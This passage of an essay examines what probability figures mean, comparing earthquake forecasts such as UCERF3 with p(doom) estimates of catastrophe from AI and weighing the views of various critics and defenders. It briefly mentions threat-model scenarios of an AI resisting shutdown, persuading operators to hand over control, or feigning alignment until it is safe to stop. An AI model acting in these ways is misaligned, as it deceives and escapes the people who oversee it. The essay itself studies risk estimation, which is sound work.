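Low results are common because a single low answer can make the whole product low, and no high answer can raise it again. Four steps at 60% each multiply to about 13%. Adding a fifth step at 10% lowers the product to 1.3%, and a sixth at 100% leaves it unchanged.

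The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the 5,000 results. To calculate a geometric mean, you multiply n values together and take the nth root, which gives very small values much more influence than they have in an ordinary average. Bates did this with the odds and then converted the answer back to a probability. If one model of the risk gives 20% and another gives 0.2%, their ordinary average is 10.1%, but their geometric mean, calculated the same way, is about 2.2%.

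Forecasters often pool several people's opinions with the geometric mean, which has done well in tests of this use. But Bates described the 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in. If you think the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, your probability of catastrophe is 10.1%, and you would lose money on average by offering bets at 2.2%, the figure given by the geometric mean of the odds. Readers of the essay raised this objection. The ordinary average of Bates's simulations is about 9.6%. Bates replied that any single figure hides the shape of the distribution, which was the essay's real subject.

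The same 42 people's answers can produce at least six different headline figures:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk | 23.2% |
| Average answer for each step, multiplied together | 18.7% |
| Each person's own steps multiplied, then an ordinary average | 17.3% |
| Steps picked at random from different people, then an ordinary average | 9.6% |
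| Each person's own steps multiplied, then a geometric mean | 2.3% |
| Steps picked at random from different people, then a geometric mean | 1.6% |

(If the computer picks each step independently, the ordinary average of the products should equal the product of the ordinary averages. The gap between 18.7% and 9.6% therefore suggests that Bates's average for each step was not an ordinary one either.)

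Mixing different people's answers lowers the result because pessimists tend to be pessimistic about several steps at once. Mixing removes a bias if this pessimism is just temperament. But if the steps really are related, for instance because an AI that is hard to align would also be hard to contain, mixing discards that information and makes the risk look too small. Bates acknowledged that the method fails when the steps are strongly related. We can't tell from the survey whether the pessimism comes from temperament or from the way AI works.

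### Counting comparable cases

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to begin from history. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, accepts that superhuman AI has no precedent in an important sense, but argues that it belongs at least loosely to several classes of event whose outcomes we can count. He offers the results as starting points that people should then adjust. For the risk of extinction within fifty years, his weighted averages are:

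| Comparison | What he counts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species it drives extinct | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinctions, of which there have been none | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioweapons | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

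The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

The comparison with a new species is the most alarming, and people who worry about AI often use it. Many large animals died out soon after humans arrived. The estimate is high if the reference class consists only of humans, and much lower if it includes every species that was cleverer than its neighbours. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. He also notes, in our favour, that people can control much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. One reason to think that the class of known threats gives too low a figure for AI is that an AI might resist attempts to stop it,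 which an asteroid cannot do.

An estimate based on past inventions depends on how the analyst divides them up. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula for events that have never happened. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, it gives the next invention a 0.5/(*n* + 1) probability of causing extinction. That is about 6% after seven inventions and about 0.6% after eighty. An analyst could reach either total from the same history by grouping inventions broadly or narrowly, for example by counting nuclear technology as one invention or by listing reactors, fission bombs and hydrogen bombs separately.

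Some analysts extrapolate from smaller disasters instead, much as seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate the rate of large ones. titotal tried this with more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, whose death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking that figure seriously. The pattern holds across about three powers of ten in death toll, and the calculation extends it across seven more. If the trend bent slightly downward, the estimate would be a thousand times smaller. California's earthquake catalogue, by contrast, includes ruptures nearly as large as the ones that matter most.

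Freitas-Groff's results also depend on the event he is estimating. When he asks what share of humanity's resources AI would control, his range is 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He expects the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between his figures for extinction and his figures for AI control.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of question format comes from the public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates for their estimates as percentages. The median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates as "1-in-X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for human extinction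 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to stay close to whatever number a person has just seen. Odds remind people of lotteries. Percentages may push the other way, because the ones we meet in daily life mostly run from 1 to 100, and few people would think to write 0.000003%. Some may also regard a few per cent as the modest answer to a question they know nothing about. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and therefore gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his humility makes him wrong by a factor of 700.

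The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed testing this by presenting odds alongside common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of 600.

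The wording of a question affects experts' estimates. Grace and her colleagues gave different versions of their question to different AI researchers. When asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, researchers gave a median of 5%. The median was 10% among those asked for the chance of the same outcome through "human inability to control" advanced AI. The second figure should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome.

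### Answers a hundred billion times apart

Medians hide most of the disagreement. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI before 2100, the highest answer was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Most of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Their estimates for 2030 varied much more, from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 according to titotal. By contrast, UCERF3's highest probability of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Bay Area is less than twice its lowest.

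titotal suggests that part of the reason is that a small probability has no natural lower limit. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is below a billion or so and well above ten thousand, which limits how wrong the guess can be. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has no similar limit, and could write one in a million or one in a trillion.

The estimates disagree too much for any single p(doom) to count as a measurement. The AI specialists' 3% could be a measurement only if the superforecasters' 0.38% were a mistake, and participants who were paid to debate the question for four months did not find one. titotal goes further and concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

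Wide disagreement among forecasters doesn't show that the risk is tiny, though. Much of the hundred-billion-fold range lies among very small estimates, and the group's average hardly changes if a sceptic says one in a hundred billion instead of one in a million. If nine forecasters give answers between those two values and a tenth says 10%, the average is still about 1%. Anyone who wants to call the risk negligible therefore needs a reason, other than the width of the range, to think the tenth forecaster is wrong.

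Closer agreement among the forecasters would have been only weak evidence that their estimates were accurate. titotal describes how a prominent researcher's guess of 5% could become the moderate position simply because others had heard it and didn't want to stray too far from it. The tournament's organisers gave participants earlier experts' estimates as background reading, so even the forecasters who agreed may not have reached their numbers independently.

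## What the probability of a single event means

The 1999 USGS fact sheet *Calculating the Earthquake Odds* gives a 70% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the Bay Area before 2030. By December 2026 no such earthquake had happened. Whether or not one happens in the remaining three years, the outcome won't prove the forecast right or wrong. The forecast allowed a 30% chance of no earthquake, and an earthquake would also be compatible with a forecast of 40% or 95%.

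Twenty-seven quiet years don't show that the 70% was wrong either. At a constant rate, a 70% chance over thirty years means about 0.04 earthquakes a year, which gives anyone who still accepts that rate a probability of about 11% for the remaining three years. The 70% was based on what people knew in 1999, before the quiet years that the 11% also takes into account.

So it is hard to say what would make "70% by 2030" true or false. In *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2003), the statisticians Philip Stark and David Freedman tried the standard interpretations of probability on the USGS figure, officially 0.7 ± 0.1, and concluded that none of them applied. In their view, the figure is the output of an unreliable model.

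### Symmetry and frequency

A probability needs an interpretation that connects the mathematics to the world, because the axioms of probability alone don't give it a meaning. The axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, require that probabilities are never negative, that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, and that the probability of either of two incompatible events is the sum of their separate probabilities. The sizes of a pie's slices, measured as fractions of the whole, follow the same rules even though they aren't probabilities.

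The oldest interpretation relies on symmetry. Nothing about a well-made die favours one face over another, so each face has a probability of one sixth. Stark (2022), in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, points out that this reasoning fails even for a thumbtack, which can land point up or point down but has no symmetry between the two. Similarly, an earthquake either happens or doesn't, but that doesn't make its probability 50%. Treating outcomes as equally likely can also make the answer depend on how you list them. For AI, "catastrophe or no catastrophe" gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, while "extinction, permanent loss of control or neither" gives 67%.

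On the frequency interpretation, the figure would be the share of repetitions of 2000–2030 in which a large earthquake occurs, but nobody can repeat those years. A statistics blogger at Minimally Sufficient asks whether 2030–2060 and 2060–2090 would count as repetitions. They wouldn't if elastic rebound is right, because the faults will have built up different amounts of strain by then. A frequency taken over many thirty-year periods would average out the effect of elapsed time, which UCERF3 adjusts for.

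Stark also objects to an earlier step, in which seismologists turn a rate into a probability. If magnitude 8 earthquakes happen about once a century, people readily infer a 1% chance each year. But this follows only if earthquakes happen at random, which the Poisson formula assumes and the catalogue can't establish. His lecture slides, *P-values, Probability, Priors, Rabbits, Quantifauxcation, and Cargo-Cult Statistics*, give two examples. If one person in your group of 100 will die in the next year, most of us would put your chance of being that person at 1%. If one person in the group is named Philip, it would be silly to say that you have a 1% chance of being Philip, although the rate is the same. Stark concludes that ignorance is different from randomness. But the examples could also suggest that the 1% does measure ignorance, since the obvious difference between them is that you know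 your own name and don't know when you will die.

The seismologist Roger Musson has defended the frequency interpretation with a thought experiment. Ideally, he says, we would observe the same year in 100,000 independent parallel universes and count how often the shaking exceeded a given level. We can't do that, but a computer can simulate those years from a model of where earthquakes occur, how often, and with what effects. *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?* (Mulargia, Stark and Geller, 2017) quotes this argument and calls it circular, since the simulated earthquakes are random only because Musson assumed that real ones are.

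Musson's parallel universes explain what a seismologist means by a probability of 72%, although a simulation can't show that its own odds are correct. The same picture works for AI, where Hubinger's 10% would mean that everyone dies in one of ten possible versions of the next decade. But Hubinger hasn't described a program for generating those versions like the one Musson uses to generate his universes.

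### Degrees of belief

The 70% could instead be a credence, or degree of belief. Stark objects that this changes the subject from geology to psychology. On this interpretation, someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads is reporting that he believes in heads exactly as strongly as tails, rather than describing the coin. Two people can then give different probabilities for the same earthquake without either being wrong. To refute one of them, you would have to show that he doesn't hold the belief or that it conflicts with his other beliefs. Stark thinks credences may be good enough for personal decisions, such as how to bet your own money, but a government forecast has to serve millions of people who don't share the forecaster's beliefs.

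It is also unclear whose belief an official forecast would be. UCERF3's 72% is a weighted average of thousands of calculations, and some of the weights came from a poll. Perhaps nobody at the meeting had a credence of 72%. Hubinger's p(doom) doesn't have this problem, because he said whose belief it was.

### The output of a model

Stark and Freedman therefore interpret the probability of a single event as a number that a model produces. A model's probabilities can still have consequences that people can check. Freedman and Richard Berk treated probability models as "empirical commitments". Someone who models coin tosses as fair and independent is committed to predictions about how often long runs of heads occur. Over enough tosses, people can detect that this model is slightly wrong, because a coin lands with the same side up as it started about 51% of the time.

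On this view, the meaning of the 70% depends on everything else the model implies about earthquakes. Stark compares the usual models to a casino in which a dealer turns over one card each year, and a card with a number on it means an earthquake of that magnitude. Seismologists argue about how many eights are in the deck and whether the dealer reshuffles. He thinks the comparison would be apt if the physics of earthquakes were random, if the deck described past earthquakes compactly and accurately, or if it helped to predict future ones, but he denies that any of these is true.

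Mulargia and colleagues studied 20,547 Italian earthquakes since 1981 and found that the longer it had been since the last earthquake, the longer the expected wait for the next. Under a constant-rate model, elapsed time would make no difference, and under an elastic rebound model, the wait would get shorter. The mismatch is serious, but only 19 of those earthquakes were destructive, with a magnitude of 5.5 or more, so the pattern may be weak evidence about how a single large fault builds up to a magnitude 7 earthquake.

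*Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* gives a more sympathetic version of the model view, treating seismic forecasts as conditional probabilities. A forecast of 72% means that the chance is 72% given a certain body of knowledge and a certain set of models. That claim is true or false, and anyone with the code can check it. Whether to act on it is a separate question. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues argue that if a model is non-linear, the slightest imperfection can make its output seriously misleading when people use it as a probability for decisions.

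Carlsmith's 5% also comes from a model, although a very small one, and anyone can check that his six numbers multiply to about 5%. Hubinger's 10% may come from a model in his head.

### What "± 0.1" could refer to

A pollster's margin of error describes how much the result would vary from one random sample to another. The ± 0.1 can't be that kind of margin, because nobody drew a random sample of thirty-year periods.

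A margin of error around a credence also makes little sense, at least for a single bet. If credences of 60% and 80% in an earthquake seem equally reasonable to you, you should bet just as you would if you had settled on 70%.

The margin could also describe how much the result varies between versions of the model. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026), who write about natural hazards in general, want forecasters to publish this variation. A bare figure of 15%, they point out, doesn't show whether the models agree or whether it is "merely the average of widely divergent assessments". But the variation covers only the models that somebody chose to include. If those models share a mistake, the true uncertainty is larger, so Stark and Freedman have good reason to call the ± 0.1 as shaky as the 0.7. (Hubinger's "greater than 10%" has a lower limit and no upper one.)

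### Specifying comparable trials

Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan have worked for more than a decade on interpreting earthquake forecasts in a way that data can test. A forecast involves both natural variability and our lack of knowledge, since earthquakes would vary even if we had the right model, and we don't know which model is right. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2017), Marzocchi and Jordan therefore reject both the purely subjective reading, which treats all probability as a measure of what we don't know, and the purely frequentist one, which treats it all as natural variability.

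Their solution begins with what they call an experimental concept. The forecaster specifies a collection of past and future observations and judges them to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti then implies that the sequence has a definite but unknown long-run frequency. The forecast is about this frequency, and each model is an attempt to estimate it.

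Marzocchi and Montanari illustrate the approach with L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, where scientists used 11 models, each with several settings. On average, the models give a 10% chance that ground acceleration will exceed about 0.26 g (roughly a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) within fifty years. Each trial counts as 1 if the shaking exceeds that level and 0 if it doesn't. The models give different estimates of the long-run share of 1s, and the spread of these estimates expresses how uncertain scientists are. If the true share lies outside the range that the models support, the whole set of models leaves something out. This is an ontological error, a concept Marzocchi and Jordan developed in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (2014).

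This answers part of Stark and Freedman's complaint about frequencies. The forecaster doesn't have to treat all thirty-year periods as alike, because the judgment of exchangeability can depend on other facts. A period that begins with the faults late in their cycles can be grouped with other such periods, perhaps from other regions. The 70% can then be read as a testable claim about the whole group.

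But someone has to choose the collection, and a different choice would give the same earthquake a different probability. The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* raises this difficulty for p(doom), citing the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that every interpretation of probability has a reference class problem. Before giving a one-off event a probability, you have to decide what kind of event it is. Marzocchi and Jordan partly answer this in *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models* (2018), which explores ways of testing the experimental concepts themselves. Such tests require data, and Marzocchi and Montanari accept that with few or no data, we can rely only on expert judgment to assess whether a forecast is reliable.

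P(doom) is in that position. The ideal collection would be civilisations that had each built superintelligence, but we know of no such civilisations. Hardly anyone would judge AI exchangeable with the members of Freitas-Groff's classes, such as new species or consumer products. So on Marzocchi and Jordan's account, Hubinger's 10% doesn't yet have a testable meaning.

### Bets and choices

Subjectivists define a credence by the bets or other choices it would justify, so they don't need a collection of trials. If your credence in a Bay Area earthquake is 72%, you should be willing to pay up to $72 for a contract that pays $100 if the earthquake happens.

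This definition also explains why credences should obey the axioms of probability. Suppose your credence is 72% that the earthquake will happen and 40% that it won't. You would then pay $72 for a contract that pays $100 if it happens and $40 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so you would spend $112 to get $100 back and be certain to lose $12. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and few people's beliefs are consistent enough to avoid one.

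Bets can also misrepresent beliefs. A Bay Area homeowner might pay $80 for the earthquake contract even if she thinks the probability of an earthquake is below 80%, because the money would arrive when she most needed it. The problem is worse for extinction, since nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die.

A pessimist can bet on extinction by taking the money first. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2036 should be willing to accept $100 now and promise to repay about $111 in 2036, because she thinks there is only a 90% chance that anyone will be alive to settle the debt. Someone whose credence is 0.1% should promise no more than about $100.10. The two credences therefore imply different choices, so p(doom) has a meaning on this account. In practice the difference would be hard to detect, because it comes to about one percentage point of interest a year over ten years,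 and a borrower's other reasons for wanting money could easily have a larger effect.

The betting account sets a low standard, however, because it only requires a person's probabilities to be coherent. One person can have a p(doom) of 1% and another 99%, and both can avoid every Dutch book.

### Scott Alexander's defence of numbers

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends assigning probabilities to unrepeatable events. Nobody accuses experts of misusing words if they study every rocket project and conclude that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. But "unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each. Alexander argues that banning the numbers would only make the experts vaguer about what they believe.

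Alexander argues that we can give a percentage even when we know little about AI, because a probability doesn't describe how much you know. He would give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and also for a coin he suspects is biased in an unknown direction. You can ask separately how much evidence the number is based on.

The statistician Lucien Le Cam, whom Stark quotes, considered the same feature a defect, complaining that the subjective theory "blends in the same barrel all forms of uncertainty". The disagreement matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose both coins land heads ten times in a row. You should still give 50% for the fair coin, but if you initially thought every degree of bias equally likely, you should now give about 92% for the other one. Alexander is therefore right about a single bet, but you can't tell from the number alone how much the speaker should revise it after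 new evidence. His advice to ask also works better in conversation than in the news, where most people saw Hubinger's 10% in a headline.

Alexander's most substantial argument is about track records. Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and other good forecasters would reach similar figures. Their estimate changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who guessed. If a critic still denies that it is a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and says we should treat it exactly as we would a probability. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

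This gives a one-off forecast a meaning as part of the forecaster's record. But calibration is a weak standard by itself. Minimally Sufficient notes that someone who forecasts rain at its long-run frequency every day, without ever looking outside, will be perfectly calibrated. It also isn't obvious which questions belong in the record, and the blog asks whether an earthquake forecaster should get credit for predicting hot dog sales. The Cosmos Institute essayist accepts that superforecasters are calibrated on short-range questions with many precedents, but doubts that this tells us anything about an unprecedented event. P(doom) also lacks one of the properties Alexander lists, since good forecasters do not converge on it, as the superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament showed.

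He also says that someone with no knowledge at all should give a 50% chance that AI will destroy the world. This claim has the problem with symmetry, because the 50% depends on listing only two outcomes. He doesn't need the claim, since his point is that nobody is so ignorant. We know that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new tool for cracking walnuts.

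### The Popperian objection

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, and his podcast co-host Ben Chugg replied to Alexander in an episode called *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them. They don't defend the frequency interpretation. Masrani uses Bayesian statistics in his own research, but he objects to probabilities that aren't constrained by any data, real or simulated.

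In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani discusses an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord starts from the expert community's view that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task in the coming century. Masrani imagines replying that he is also an expert and puts the chance at 0.00001%. Neither side has given the other anything to criticise, so nobody learns anything. Masrani concludes that such numbers measure only how confident the speaker feels. His objection would apply to most p(doom) figures, but not to the 72% earthquake probability, because counts and measurements constrain it.

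Alexander answers that quoting an expert's probability is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming, because it points to arguments that the listener can read. That is a fair defence of quoting Yoshua Bengio's 20%, since Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, has written about his reasons at length. It wouldn't work for an estimate from someone who had published no reasons.

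The two also disagree about whether anyone can make decisions without probabilities. Alexander imagines a president who learns that a flying saucer is about to land. The president has no model of alien visits, but he will alert the military and not the banana plantations. Alexander concludes that he must think an attack more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani denies that any probability is involved. In his account, the president thinks of several responses, criticises them, asks advisers to do the same, and chooses whichever one survives. Masrani adds that criticism, unlike multiplying probabilities by values, can lead to new options. For example, a friend who can't decide whether to quit his job may do best to go part-time.

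This describes well how people often decide. But the criticism that alerting banana plantations "won't accomplish anything" looks a lot like a judgment that an attack on them is improbable. And if two plans survive criticism, Masrani advises more of it, which doesn't help a president who has twenty-four hours. Masrani does think we should act on the risk from AI, because Alexander and others successfully criticised his first decision, which was to do nothing.

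*Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay, applies the same objection to p(doom). It argues that no outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was mistaken, because the forecaster can point to the other 70% if AI goes well and to the 30% if it goes badly. It concludes that such a number describes the forecaster's state of mind and, because it can't be wrong about the world, tells us nothing about it.

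As it stands, this argument would also rule out the 72%, because no single outcome can refute that either. We can also learn about the world from someone's state of mind. A doctor who says she is fairly sure your ankle isn't broken is reporting her own confidence, but you still learn something about your ankle, because doctors have seen many ankles and found out afterwards which were broken. For p(doom), we have no such evidence that AI researchers' confidence rises and falls with the actual risk.

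The essayist's better argument is that no accepted model turns measurements of AI systems, such as how often they deceive people in a laboratory, into a chance of extinction. A forecaster can therefore replace one route to catastrophe with another and raise the estimate from 5% to 7.5% without contradicting any data. Early in the COVID pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists could put hospitalisation rates into models and compare the results with actual deaths. Seismologists also have models that connect slip rates and trench records to the 72%, even if Stark thinks poorly of those models.

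Serious calculations often have rough inputs, such as the weights in UCERF3, so the essay's answer to "shmrobability" offers too stark a choice. It argues that if p(doom) is a rough guide, people should stop using it to calculate expected values, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the standards for one.

### Judgment in both numbers

The 72% earthquake probability depends on models and weights that experts chose, so people are wrong to call it a frequency, as they often do when contrasting it with p(doom), which they call a mere belief. Mulargia and colleagues treat this reliance on expert opinion as an admission that the method is unscientific. They say that a high-school student and a Nobel laureate given the same data will calculate the same gravitational force without consulting an expert. By that standard, hardly any forecast about a complicated system would be scientific.

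The second half is closer to the truth, but "mere" is too vague about what is missing. Someone who distrusts the 72% can object to one input at a time. A seismologist who rejects elastic rebound can remove the renewal models and get about 64%. One who doubts a fault's slip rate can dig a trench across the fault, and the result may persuade people on both sides. Someone who distrusts Hubinger's 10% can dispute his reason, that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but can't tell how much the figure would fall if he were wrong about that.

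This depends partly on what forecasters choose to publish. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his premises, so a critic can halve the third, from 40% to 20%, and calculate that the total falls to about 2.6%. But that premise concerns how much harder it is to build AI systems that don't seek power than ones that do, and no physical evidence like that from a trench dug across a fault will settle it. The critic would have to defend the 20% with the same kinds of argument that Carlsmith used for the 40%.

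## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Seismologists can estimate probabilities from their data because large earthquakes have happened before, the rate changes slowly, and researchers broadly agree on what causes earthquakes. It also helps that small earthquakes reveal something about large ones, and that human decisions don't affect the San Andreas fault. Estimates of extreme risk from AI have less support in each of these respects, though the gap is much larger in some than in others.

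### Past events of the same kind

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using p(doom), not to forecasting as such. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do because of a probability has to justify that probability to people who doubt it. They know of only three ways to do this: counting past cases, deducing the number from a theory, or relying on a forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI, starting with the first, because there are no past cases to count.

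Narayanan and Kapoor rank forecasts by how well past cases support them. Earlier coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Past cases are a weaker guide in car insurance, where the choice of reference class might shift an estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to forecast. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who developed superforecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but could also count as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction from AI far harder still. They argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

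The place of earthquakes on this scale depends on their size. Estimates from the versions of UCERF3 differ far more for magnitude 8 than for magnitude 6.7, so a shortage of past cases already affects estimates for the rarest earthquakes. Still, California's record contains two ruptures close to magnitude 8, while there are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give a fictional example in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Their real example is asteroid risk, where astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin global agriculture. The closest attempts for AI assume that human-level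 AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier, and it has no bearing on whether we would lose control of such an AI.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts, and found the kind of speculation anyone might produce. Participants suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill us by accident, or look for resources in space and leave us alone. Superforecasters have learned to avoid common biases, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this training helps when there is so little evidence to apply it to. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

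Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that forecasters have done well using judgment without an obvious reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its forecasters' combined estimate was 34% by mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not attack. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that people can forecast well from imperfect precedents, but weaker evidence that they can do so with none, since armies had massed on borders many times before.

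Hickman also thinks numbers help people find out where they disagree. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. In her example, an AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The worrier had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

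The sceptic's numbers can't all be right. If the attack had a 1% chance of happening, and extinction had a one in a thousand chance of following it, then the chance of extinction was already at least one in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.001), ten times the sceptic's figure. The error somewhat supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had said "negligible" and "worrying" instead of giving numbers.

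Another objection is that unreliable estimates don't support confidence in a low risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are "likely to increase x-risk". A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and Hickman asked how much restrictions would increase it. Part of their answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

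Their case is stronger when they recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, because those policies don't depend on a particular estimate such as 10%.

### An agreed mechanism

Seismologists argue about how faults behave, but within a shared picture of plates that move, rock that strains and faults that break. For AI, people disagree about the picture itself. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies a standard formula:

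Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

For a house in San Francisco, the hazard is the probability of strong shaking, the exposure is the value of the house, and the vulnerability is the share of that value the shaking would destroy. For AI extinction, the exposure is everyone alive and everyone who would have lived later. But the hazard is specified only as "AI", a term Benthall considers too imprecise to use when human extinction is at stake. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, sets out an agenda of open questions about how to model the risk.

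*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* turns this disagreement into a mathematical argument. It argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not settle on a p(doom). It does not reject probabilities for one-off events on Popperian grounds. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value from the available evidence, as they do for the chance of a large asteroid impact. It also distinguishes p(doom) from the chance that a bridge will fail, because engineers who disagree about a bridge can inspect it, and they interpret a crack in the same way.

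The essay's example of a clash between frameworks involves two well-known writers on AI risk. Nick Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a mocking parable in which AI is an incoming asteroid and Bostrom's reasoning belongs to a cult. (The essayist uses them only as illustrations. Bostrom's paper considers every risk from 1% to 99% and doesn't defend one.)

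A Bayesian reasoner has to give each theory some probability before seeing any evidence. One well-known rule halves a theory's probability for each extra bit (binary digit) needed to describe it, so theories with shorter descriptions start out more probable. But the length of a description depends on the language. If the language has a basic term for deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well until it is safe to stop, a story that ends in catastrophe may be short and one in which institutions adapt may be long. In a language built around institutions, the second story could be the shorter one. The essayist calls this reversal the complexity inversion.

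For example, suppose a high-risk theory gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and a low-risk theory gives 1%. If the high-risk theory is ten bits shorter in Anna's language, she starts out thinking it is about 1,000 times more probable (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so her p(doom) is about 90%. If the low-risk theory is ten bits shorter in Ben's language, his p(doom) is about 1.1%.

The essay's other main premise is that evidence about AI won't bring Anna's and Ben's estimates closer together, as evidence normally would, because both their theories predict another year without a catastrophe. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two theories by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is on one theory than on the other. If that ratio stays close to 1, Anna's and Ben's odds barely change. News may even move people's estimates further apart. If an AI model discovered many unknown security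 flaws, someone in Yudkowsky's camp could raise their estimate because they conclude that AI's abilities are outrunning our control of it, while someone in Bostrom's camp could lower theirs because they expect the warning to finally make regulators act.

The essay also raises a problem with defining doom. "Permanent loss of humanity's potential" means that at some point recovery becomes impossible forever. No finite stretch of history can confirm this, so any rule that sorts simulated futures into doom and not doom will misclassify some of them. This is a problem for broad definitions of existential catastrophe, but much less so for a question like Hubinger's, whether all humans will be dead within ten years, because anyone alive at the end of that period would know the answer.

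The reader who raised the example of a planet facing its first meteor also objected that arguments about AI doom are about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and that the everyday world is full of evidence about those. The reader argued that an ideal reasoner with enough patience could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence and see what happens to them. The essayist replied that computing power can't replace evidence, because if several theories fit everything observed so far, the reasoner won't know which one to simulate.

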